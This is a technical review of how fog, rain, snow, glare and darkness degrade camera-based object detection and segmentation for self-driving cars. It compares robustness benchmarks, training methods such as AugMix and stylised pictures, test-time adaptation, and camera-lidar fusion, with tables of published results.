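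Adaptation also helps little when conditions are mixed. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one set of means and variances cannot suit both fog and noise. Schneider and colleagues argue that adaptation suits cars because a car takes many images in a row in the same storm. That is true on an open road, but a tunnel, a bridge or spray from a passing lorry can change the images within a second.

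Batch size is also a practical difficulty. Without using the stored values, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to match the unadapted network, and got most of the benefit with 32 to 64. At 17 images a second, a car needs almost 4 seconds to collect 64 images, and at 50 km/h it travels more than 50 metres in that time. It could process each image immediately using values from the previous ones, but it would then adapt late to a sudden change.

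Consecutive camera images are also far more alike than the photographs in these experiments. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so each batch showed many different objects. Sixty-four consecutive images from a car may all show the same lorry. The means and variances would then reflect the lorry as well as the weather, and adapting to them could make the network worse at recognising whatever comes next. Averaging over more images would reduce this problem but make the network slower to adapt.

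For a car, the most plausible version is a cautious one that changes only the means and variances, gives the stored values substantial weight, and averages over many seconds. Tests on shuffled photographs can't show whether it works on the road. Developers would need to test it on continuous video with changing weather, including a return to clear conditions.

### More photographs and larger networks

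Training on more photographs can improve robustness without any special method. The comparisons by Schneider and colleagues and *The Many Faces of Robustness* allow a rough separation of the effects of size, data and training method:

| Network | Training pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 69.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 66.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, same version | 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 51.7 |
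| ResNeXt-101, wider version | 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 45.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 |

Tripling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, lowered the mCE by 7 points. Adding the Instagram pictures without changing the network's design lowered it by 15 points, although part of this gain may reflect better accuracy on all images. Altering ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs was about as effective on this benchmark as collecting billions more.

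The extra photographs may be more useful on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that an Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, a difference of only 1 point, compared with 7 points for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The two networks also differ in size, so training may not explain the whole result. Web pictures may also include conditions similar to the new corruptions.

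More data helps with some kinds of change more than others. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50 pretrained on a collection ten times the size of ImageNet had an error of 62.8% on artistic versions of objects, compared with 53.2% using DeepAugment and AugMix together. On ImageNet-A's difficult but unaltered photographs, the larger collection gave the better accuracy, 11.4% against 3.9%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that some networks trained on even larger collections beat DeepAugment on the artistic pictures, though those collections may contain similar pictures. It also found only a weak relationship between robustness to simulated corruptions and robustness to artistic versions of objects. Extra training data for a car should therefore cover the conditions on its roads instead of just adding more of the same scenes.

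### Convolution or attention

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers often change the training method and data as well as the design. Mintun and colleagues tested several networks that other researchers had trained. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Network | Type | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | convolutional | 52.1 | 52.2 |
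| ResNeSt-50 | mainly convolutional | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| ViT-S | transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |

ResNeSt-50 and the small vision transformer are almost equal on both benchmarks, so a network can reach that level without being a transformer. This comparison does not show which design would do better with identical training. The two EfficientNets, by contrast, share a design. The Noisy Student method, which combines data augmentation with a new training procedure, lowered the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

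Later experiments also suggest that training explains much of the apparent advantage of newer designs. Modern training brought an ordinary ResNet-50 close to these designs in Burgert and colleagues' tests with shuffled pictures. *ImageNet-D* found that pretraining on a large dataset made a ConvNeXt more robust to its synthetic objects. Neither experiment tested weather, but both give reason not to attribute a robust score to attention or convolution alone.

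The ImageNet-C scores given here for these methods date from 2019 to 2021. For newer networks trained on web pictures, a good score is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, as the LAION-C results showed.

### The cost to a car

Making a network more robust does not have to lower its accuracy on clean images. AugMix and DeepAugment slightly improved clean accuracy on ImageNet, and training with noise left it almost unchanged. Training on stylised photographs lowered it by 1 to 3 points, even in combination with other methods. For a car that drives mostly in clear weather, such a loss could outweigh a gain in conditions it rarely encounters.

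Altering the training pictures adds computation during training, but none in the car. AugMix with its consistency term processes three versions of every picture. For adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues made 80 further passes through the training set and also had to train the noise generator. Ten passes with speckle noise, a related but simpler noise, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.4%, although most of that gain was on noise.

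Larger networks need more computation for every image, which limits their use in a car. Recalculating means and variances adds little work. Tent must also calculate how each adjustable weight affects the entropy, which requires a backward pass through the network and could roughly double the computation per image. A car with little computing power to spare would gain more from varied training pictures, which don't slow down the finished network.

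## How rain, snow, fog and glare change a road camera's image

Training on altered pictures helps a car only if those pictures resemble what its camera records in bad weather. Fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness each change the light that reaches the camera differently. Some of these changes leave enough information in the image for a better network to use, while others destroy it.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light. They deflect some of an object's light away from the camera, and they deflect daylight from all around into it. This added light, called airlight, covers the scene with a pale veil. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, simulated fog with the same optical model that Kar and colleagues later used:

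$$I=R\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

As in their version, $R$ is the clear image, $A$ the airlight, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog, so $t$ is the share of an object's light that gets through. Two surfaces at the same distance receive the same airlight, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$I_1-I_2=(R_1-R_2)\,t$$

Contrast, measured as this difference in brightness, therefore falls in proportion to $t$. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through. Solving $e^{-\beta d}=0.05$ gives $d\approx 3/\beta$, so a visibility of 150 metres means a $\beta$ of about 0.02 per metre. The table gives invented brightness values for a dark coat in front of a grey wall in this fog, with an airlight of 210.

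| Distance | Light that gets through | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 50 m | 37% | 140 | 177 | 37 |
| 100 m | 14% | 184 | 198 | 14 |
| 150 m | 5% | 201 | 206 | 5 |

Each additional 50 metres of distance reduces the contrast to 37% of what it was, so distant objects vanish first. A fast car needs to detect these objects early, because at 100 km/h it covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds.

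According to *SynFog* (2024), fog scatters all visible colours about equally, so every colour fades towards the same grey. The model assumes that the fog is uniform and that the airlight is the same everywhere, which is reasonable by day. At night, however, headlights and street lamps make some parts of the fog much brighter than others.

### Rain

Most raindrops are too far from the camera to appear individually. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated that in rain of 50 mm per hour, only about 1.2% of the drops cover at least one pixel. The rest act like thin fog. In their formula, the share of light that gets through $d$ kilometres of rain is $e^{-0.312R^{0.67}d}$, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 50 mm per hour, 65% of the light gets through 100 metres of rain, compared with 14%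 for the fog described above.

Nearby raindrops appear as streaks because they move during the exposure. A large drop falls at about 8 metres per second, so it moves about 4 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure. It covers each pixel for only a small part of that time, so most of the light the pixel records still comes from the background. The drop refracts light from a field of view 165° wide, much wider than an ordinary camera's, so it has the average brightness of a large part of the scene. Streaks therefore stand out against dark backgrounds and almost disappear against the sky.

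Drops on the windscreen or lens degrade the image for longer because they stay in place from one frame to the next. Each drop bends light like a small lens, and a camera focused on the road also blurs the drop itself. For example, by the standard defocus formula, a camera with a 6 mm focal length, an f/2 aperture and 3.6-micrometre pixels, focused at 6 metres, spreads each point of a drop 5 centimetres away over a disc about 100 pixels across. A single drop can therefore smear a distant pedestrian into the background.

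Rain also makes the road reflect headlights, vehicles and buildings, which can produce false edges and hide lane markings. Passing tyres throw up spray that can cover a whole vehicle. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clouds and puddles reduce segmentation accuracy more than streaks alone.

Tremblay and colleagues' tests on real rain also suggest that streaks are not the main problem. The rainy pictures in nuScenes, a driving dataset, show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. Yet a detector was only about half as accurate on them as on the dataset's clear pictures. The two sets show different scenes, which may explain part of the gap.

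### Snow

A snowflake falls much more slowly than a raindrop, but the car drives into it. At 50 km/h, the car moves 7 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure, so flakes near the camera become streaks that spread outwards from the direction of travel. Unlike a raindrop, a flake is mostly opaque, so it hides what is behind it, usually for only one or two images.

Snow on the ground stays in place and covers lane markings and kerbs. Even where white paint showed through, it would be hard to distinguish from the snow. A snowy road also reflects so much light that automatic exposure may darken the image, leaving little detail in a pedestrian's dark coat.

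Snow can also change the objects themselves or block the camera. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *S2R-Bench* that existing simulations leave out snow-covered cars and ice and snow on the sensor. On snowy days, they also recorded images blurred by mist, which formed because of the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors.

### Glare and darkness

A camera pixel saturates above a certain brightness and records the same maximum value however much brighter the scene gets. Suppose the maximum is 255, and a white van and the low sun's glow behind it would produce values of 300 and 400. The camera records 255 for both, so the van's outline disappears and no later processing can restore it from that image.

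Glare also affects pixels that are not saturated. Bright light scatters inside the lens and on dirt or scratches on the windscreen, which brightens darker parts of the picture. This scattered light, called flare, lowers contrast as airlight does, but it doesn't increase with an object's distance.

Dark scenes are hard to capture because few photons reach the camera. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, the number varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, a variation called shot noise. By day, a wall might send 10,000 photons to a pixel and a slightly darker coat 9,000. The difference of 1,000 is ten times the wall's shot noise of 100. With 1% of that light, the averages are 100 and 90, and the difference of 10 is no larger than the wall's shot noise. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise as much as the difference between coat and wall.

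A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In the example camera's image, a car crossing the road 20 metres away at 50 km/h moves about 23 pixels during a 20-millisecond exposure.

### What the camera and the car can correct

A camera with high dynamic range (HDR) combines short and long exposures, or uses pixels of different sensitivity, to record both bright and dark parts of a scene. HDR and other common equipment solve only some of these problems:

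| Equipment | Can correct | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure control | an image that is too bright or too dark overall | a scene with important detail in both sunlight and deep shadow |
| HDR | most scenes with both sunlight and shadow | strong flare, a shortage of photons, some movement between exposures |
| Wipers | drops and snow on the glass in front of the camera | whatever lands between strokes |
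| Heating | ice and condensation | mud, or slush that builds up faster than it melts |

Wipers and heating affect only the glass, so they cannot remove fog from the air or snow from the lane markings. A wiper blade also covers part of the view as it passes.

### Adding weather to clear pictures

ImageNet-C's weather filters ignore the distance to objects, but more realistic simulations use it. Sakaridis and colleagues built Foggy Cityscapes this way from the stereo pairs in Cityscapes. An object's shift between the left and right images gives its distance, but some pixels cannot be matched, which leaves holes in the distance map.

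To fill the holes, they divided each picture into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the reliable distances in each patch. Where a patch had too few reliable distances, they used the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. They then calculated the transmission at each pixel and smoothed the result, using the clear picture to locate the edges. This produced five versions of each picture, with visibility from 600 metres down to 50.

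*SynFog* reports that this procedure leaves holes and breaks in the simulated fog where the distances are wrong. According to *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), the smoothing also copies colour patterns into the transmission, so a flat, striped surface can get stripes of thicker and thinner fog. That paper reduces the problem by using the labelled outlines of objects as a guide. Sunny pictures are unsuitable because sharp shadows don't belong in fog. For their highest-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only 550 of 3,475 finely labelled pictures, all with overcast skies.

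For rain, Tremblay and colleagues first apply the fog-like veil according to distance. A physical simulator then calculates the path of every drop larger than 1 mm, accounting for the car's speed and the camera's exposure time. For each drop, the program picks a matching streak from a database, sets its brightness from the surrounding scene, blurs it if it is out of focus, and blends it into the picture. The user can choose any rainfall rate, but the program doesn't make the roads look wet.

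To add wet surfaces, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters pictures while another is trained to tell them from real ones. The GAN learned the look of wet roads and dark skies, but it also added the reflection of a pole where there was no pole and blurred the whole image, probably because the real rainy pictures it was trained on had drops on the lens. Sixty-seven people rated the realism of the rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.77, the GAN's pictures 0.68, the physical simulation 0.44 and a combination of the two 0.52. The GAN outscored the physical simulation despite the false reflections, so such ratings are a poor guide to whether a picture is physically correct.

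Tijink and colleagues add wet surfaces to pictures without training a network on rainy ones. Their program identifies the ground, mirrors the scene onto it with some blur, and adds irregular puddles, fog and ten layers of rain streaks at different distances. In a study with 77 people, about 61% of the ratings for these pictures were 4 or 5 out of 5. A GAN-based method did about as well, but only after the researchers discarded its pictures with obvious errors.

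Adding artificial rain to a photograph taken in clear weather does not change how the people in it behave. Pedestrians still have no umbrellas or hoods, drivers have not slowed down or switched on their headlights, and cyclists are as common as on a dry day. Tests on such pictures therefore measure how a network handles the optical effects of rain, but not how it handles the changes in traffic that rain brings.

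### Weather from image generators

Newer image generators can add weather to a picture from a written instruction. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with two libraries of simple filters. It used 40 clear pictures from ACDC, a dataset of real driving images that also covers fog, rain, snow and night. Three AI models judged whether each result looked like the intended condition and left the scene otherwise unchanged. They accepted 95% of the best generator's pictures and 26% of the better filter library's. The filters came closest to the generators in fog, where the better library had 64% of its pictures accepted.

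The judges accepted 92% of the real snow pictures and 93% of the real rain pictures, so by this test the best generator's snow and rain were as convincing as real weather. That conclusion depends heavily on the judges. One accepted 99% of the real pictures but only 44% of the artificial ones from all six methods, while the other two accepted over 70% of the artificial ones. The generators may also have made the weather more obvious than it is in many real pictures.

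A generator can also change the scene. When the judges rejected pictures from two of the better generators, it was usually because the content had changed, not because the weather looked unrealistic. If a generator removes a pedestrian or moves a kerb, the original labels no longer match the picture, and a network loses points for a correct answer. Simple filters almost never cause this problem.

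Other generators produce effects that earlier simulations often lacked. *RealWeather* (2026) shows drops on the windscreen, wiper effects, splashes and snow cover in generated driving video. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which combines computer graphics with a diffusion model, names the spray from vehicles as a remaining difficulty, along with adding heavy fog while preserving the distant background. (A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step.)

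Generated weather can be useful for training even if it isn't perfect. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) created training images with simulation, a GAN and a diffusion model, and reports that segmentation on real ACDC images improved by 1.85% overall and 4.62% at night. But a gain from training doesn't show that a network's score on generated snow would predict its score on real snow. Ruck and colleagues judged the pictures but didn't test any driving network on them.

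### Whether simulated weather predicts real performance

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this directly for simple filters. They measured the accuracy of a range of segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, using real ACDC images and Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

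| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks, though not for every condition. This conclusion is too optimistic for a carmaker. Networks that are better overall score higher on both real and simulated corruptions, which raises the correlation between the two scores even if the simulation is poor. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy networks lose. It could be perfect even if every network lost three times as much accuracy in real snow as in simulated snow.

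The fog filter ignores distance, which may explain its weak result. The result for night is less surprising, since the brightness filter makes pictures lighter. ImageNet-C has no rain filter, so the study could not compare simulated rain with real rain.

S2R-Bench gives some idea of how much the loss of accuracy can vary. Wang and colleagues recorded real snow, fog and strong light on the roads around Beijing, then used several programs to add similar conditions to their clear recordings. The table shows the average precision, in percent, of a camera-based detector trained on clear pictures to locate cars in three dimensions.

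| Condition | Real | Simulated, three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 |

(A fourth program gave 38.8 in every condition, so it evidently left the camera pictures unchanged.) In light snow, the simulations came fairly close to the real results. In fog, the detector scored about three to four times as high on simulated pictures as on real ones. The two sets of pictures show different scenes, so harder real scenes could explain part of the gap. Still, both studies suggest that simple fog filters are a poor way to estimate performance in real fog.

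Artificial rain on a test track avoids the need to edit rain into pictures, but it also differs from natural rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report measurements from one outdoor facility where a setting of 50 mm per hour produced an average of 31 mm per hour. In their own tests, the rain along two paths through the same 2.4 by 7.2 metre area was equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour. They checked the effect on perception with lidar, so their results do not show how closely artificial rain reproduces the camera errors that natural rain causes.

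### Missed and missing information

A network can miss a pedestrian in bad weather either because it doesn't use the evidence of her in the image or because the image contains none. In the second case, the image would be the same without her, apart from random noise. The network computes its answer from the image alone, so training cannot teach it to tell whether she is there.

In the fog example, one case turns into the other as distance increases. Suppose the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. At 150 metres, the pedestrian's coat differs from the wall by 5 levels, and she covers about 100 pixels in the example camera's image. Averaging over those pixels reduces the noise to 0.2 levels, so the evidence is strong even though she is hard to see. At 300 metres, the difference is only 0.25 levels and she covers about 25 pixels, which reduces the noise only to 0.4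 levels, so even the best possible network could do little better than guess.

Sakaridis and colleagues' experiments show that networks miss available information. Their segmentation network, trained on clear pictures, scored 34.9% mIoU on 101 real foggy images. Further training on 498 pictures with simulated fog raised the score to 37.8%. Both scores are for the same real images, so the network must have learned to use information already in them. On simulated fog, the improvement was largest for objects more than 50 metres away.

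They also tried dehazing, which processes an image to remove the fog before the network receives it. Without further training, this lowered the score or left it almost unchanged, with results from 29.3% to 34.7%. Dehazing amplifies faint differences, but it also amplifies noise and cannot add information about the scene.

Bad weather can push the confidence of a correct detection below the threshold for accepting it, so the object is missed. Some of these objects may be recoverable without retraining the network. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover them, and how many false alarms this adds.

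If a retrained network succeeds on an image, the image contained the information it needed. Proving that information is missing is harder, because a better network might succeed where the retrained one failed. The clearest cases of missing information are saturated pixels and an opaque layer of slush on the lens. Tracking software can also use earlier images, which may contain information missing from the current one.

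Training can also teach a network to infer what the camera can't see. On a snow-covered road, it can estimate where the lane is from tyre tracks, trees and the line of parked cars, often correctly. These estimates are least reliable where the road is unusual, such as at roadworks. When glare from a low sun hides a pedestrian, there may be no nearby clues that she is there, and the car then needs another sensor or a lower speed.

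## How road detection and segmentation perform in bad weather

Simulated snow or sensor noise can reduce the accuracy of a camera-based detector for driving almost to zero, while simulated fog often leaves most of it intact. Lidar limits some of these losses, and better training recovers part of them. It is hard to judge whether the remaining accuracy is enough for driving, because the usual scores average over objects that differ greatly in importance.

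### Detectors on corrupted pictures

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to three detection datasets. Pascal-C and COCO-C contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C contains street scenes. If $P_{c,s}$ is a detector's mAP under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

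$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The rPC is the share of its clean score that a detector keeps. The table gives all values in percent.

| Test set | Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60 |
| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50 |
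| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57 |
| COCO-C | Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65 |
| Cityscapes-C | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33 |

The same design kept 60% of its score on Pascal-C but only 33% on the street scenes in Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. Pascal-C also uses a more lenient score, with a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the Cityscapes and COCO sets use COCO's average over several thresholds.

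All three detectors in the table lost about 18 points on COCO-C. The better ones kept a larger share of their scores only because their clean scores were higher. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the stronger ResNeXt-101 added 5 points on both clean and corrupted pictures. A more elaborate set of final layers, in the detector Cascade R-CNN, added 4 points on clean pictures but only 2 on corrupted ones. Later layers can do little if the backbone has already lost the evidence of an object.

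The averages combine very different results. *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists the Cityscapes-C scores for each type of corruption. Its standard detector performs better on clean images than the one above. The table gives mAP in percent.

| | Standard training | AugMix | OA-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.2 | 39.5 | 42.7 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 15.4 | 18.1 | 20.8 |
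| Brightness | 32.0 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 29.8 | 31.2 | 37.3 |
| Motion blur | 18.3 | 19.3 | 21.9 |
| Frost | 12.3 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Snow | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The standard detector kept 71% of its clean-image score in fog, 5% in snow and 1% in Gaussian noise. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes do little harm, even though they alter the whole picture, because they leave local structure unchanged. Impulse noise does a lot of harm while altering few pixels, so the size of the change to the pixels does not explain the order of the scores.

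AugMix improved classifiers without any loss on clean images, but it lowered this detector's score on them by almost 3 points, because rotating or shifting a whole street scene moves objects out of their labelled boxes. OA-Mix, Lee and colleagues' method, avoids this by altering regions of the image separately. It also blends in more of the original image where an object stands out only weakly, so that the alterations don't erase it. OA-Mix raised the mean score on corrupted images by 5 points without lowering the score on clean ones, but the detector still scored only 5.2% in snow, which makes it useless in those conditions.

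### Stylised training for detectors

Michaelis and colleagues applied the styles of random paintings to the training images, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with ImageNet, and retrained Faster R-CNN. Style transfer doesn't move the objects, so the bounding boxes remain valid. Each cell of the table gives the clean mAP followed by the mPC.

| Training pictures | Pascal | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
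| Ordinary | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures raised the score on corrupted street scenes by 5 points, or 41%, and lowered the score on clean ones by 0.1 points. On COCO, the clean score fell by 1.7 points. Training on stylised pictures alone was a poor choice, although it gave the best rPC on all three sets. On COCO, that detector kept 66% of its clean score on corrupted pictures, but its clean score was so low that it still did worse on them than the ordinary detector.

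Stylising only the ImageNet pictures used to pretrain the backbone helped less. On COCO-C, it raised mPC by at most 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for stylising the detector's own training pictures. A carmaker would therefore do better to stylise its street-scene training pictures than to start from a robust classifier.

Even with this gain, detectors are still very weak in simulated snow. Lee and colleagues report results for a stylised detector that scored 30.5% in fog but only 3.5% in snow. Its score on clean images and its average score on corrupted ones match those of Michaelis and colleagues' jointly trained detector.

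Real weather had much smaller effects. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested it on 725 pictures for each kind of weather. They trained a separate detector on daytime pictures and tested it at night. For fog, they used Foggy Cityscapes. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | With stylised pictures added |
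|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Clear Cityscapes | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

The detector kept 85% of its score in real snow from BDD100K, while Lee and colleagues' standard detector kept 5% in simulated snow. Both figures can be correct because the amounts of snow were very different. BDD100K's weather is often mild, and many of its "rainy" pictures show only a wet road.

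Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to their simulated corruptions predicts robustness to natural ones. The direction of their results supports this, because adding stylised pictures to the training data helped in every bad condition. The size of the gains is less useful to a carmaker, because a gain of 0.4 to 0.6 points on 725 pictures could partly be chance, and the large gain came in simulated fog.

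### Segmenting corrupted and real street scenes

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) tested versions of the convolutional network DeepLabv3+ on almost 400,000 corrupted images, including street scenes from Cityscapes. Networks that did better on clean images were mostly more robust too. Hendrycks and Dietterich had not found that relative robustness improved steadily with clean accuracy among classifiers.

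Better networks still failed in some conditions. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) report in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* that DeepLabv3+ with a MobileNet-V2 backbone scored 73.0% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, but 47.7% in fog, 16.1% in frost and 10.8% in snow. The snow score is hardly better than a fixed guess would get.

They tried stylised training on Cityscapes but noticed that the stylised pictures were noisy. A network trained on them might resist noise simply because it had already learned from noise. Their alternative, Painting-by-Numbers, uses the labels that come with every segmentation dataset. It paints all the pixels of a class in one random colour, which removes the texture, and blends the result with the photograph:

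$$I_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,I_{\text{painted}}+(1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{photo}}$$

For ResNet-50, $\alpha$ varied at random between 0.70 and 0.99, so the photograph's texture kept 1% to 30% of its contrast. Half the pictures in each batch were unaltered. The method increased training time by only 2.5%.

The new training improved the score in 74% of the comparisons across 16 corruptions and five backbones, with gains of up to 25 points on noise. ResNet-50 gained almost 15 points on strong spatter, which imitates drops on the lens. However, Kamann and colleagues chose the range of $\alpha$ by testing on Gaussian noise, so the large gains on noise partly come from tuning on the test. The results on other corruptions are better evidence that the training helps.

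They attribute the improvement to a stronger shape bias, but two of their trials suggest that variety matters at least as much. Robustness did not improve when they replaced half the photographs with fully painted pictures, which contain only shapes, or when they painted each class in its average colour instead of a random one. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' results for classifiers.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides a dataset for testing on real weather. The researchers drove around Switzerland and selected about 1,000 pictures each of fog, night, rain and snow, keeping only stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daylight. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad picture, then used the clear picture and the video to label the parts they couldn't identify. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per picture.

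A convolutional network trained on Cityscapes scored 38.0% mIoU on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues then tested methods that adapt a network using unlabelled pictures from ACDC. FDA, which alters the training pictures to resemble the new ones, reached 45.7%, but several others scored around 33%, worse than with no adaptation. Such methods are attractive because labelling is slow, but in 2021 even the best of them gave only a small part of the improvement that came from training with labelled bad-weather pictures.

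ACDC keeps its four conditions separate, so it has no pictures of rain at night. *ACG*, a later test set described in *BTSeg* (2023), includes such combinations, which can be harder than either condition alone. It is smaller than ACDC, with 922 pictures from four existing datasets.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

To brake in time, a self-driving car needs a pedestrian's distance as well as her position in the image. Three-dimensional detectors therefore output boxes with positions and sizes in metres. Lidar measures distance directly, while a camera-based network must estimate it from the image.

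Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, compared 24 detectors that use cameras, lidar or both. They simulated 27 corruptions of the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The table gives percentage scores for one strong detector of each kind. The KITTI-C scores are for cars only, and the nuScenes-C scores are averages over ten classes.

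| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes-C** | | | | | | |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| **KITTI-C** | | | | | | |
| ImVoxelNet | camera | 11.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| PV-RCNN | lidar | 84.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
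| Focals Conv | both | 85.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |

On nuScenes-C, the camera-based detector lost 86% of its score in snow. The detector that used both camera and lidar lost 8% and had the best score in every kind of weather. On KITTI-C, the detector with both sensors scored far lower than the lidar-only detector in snow, rain and fog, although it scored slightly higher in clear weather. Dong and colleagues explain that corrupted pictures can cause errors in a fused detector, whereas a lidar-only detector doesn't use pictures.

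They suggest that detectors coped better on nuScenes-C because its training data already contains some bad weather. The scoring may also explain some of the difference. For cars, KITTI requires the predicted box to overlap the true one with a 3D IoU of at least 0.7, while nuScenes checks only the distance between their centres on the ground. A box of the wrong size in roughly the right place can therefore pass on nuScenes but fail on KITTI.

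The table doesn't reliably show which sensor is better in a given snowfall. Dong and colleagues used physical simulations for the lidar but ImageNet-C's simple filters for the camera, so the same severity may not represent the same amount of snow for both. The fog filter also predicted real results poorly in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests.

A car moves while its lidar scans the scene, so software has to correct the points for this movement. Errors in that correction, rather than weather, caused the largest losses for lidar. Small errors reduced CenterPoint's score from 59.3% to 11.0%. A safety case based only on weather would miss this weakness.

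Researchers were still using these benchmarks in 2026, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). The camera-lidar detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) averaged 63.1% on nuScenes-C, 6.7 points below its clean score. This was a modest improvement on BEVFusion, which averaged 61.0%, 7.4 points below its clean score. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that all the detectors it tested lost more performance when heavy fog, snow or motion blur affected both sensors at once than when only one was affected. Weather usually affects both, so tests that corrupt one sensor at a time understate the loss.

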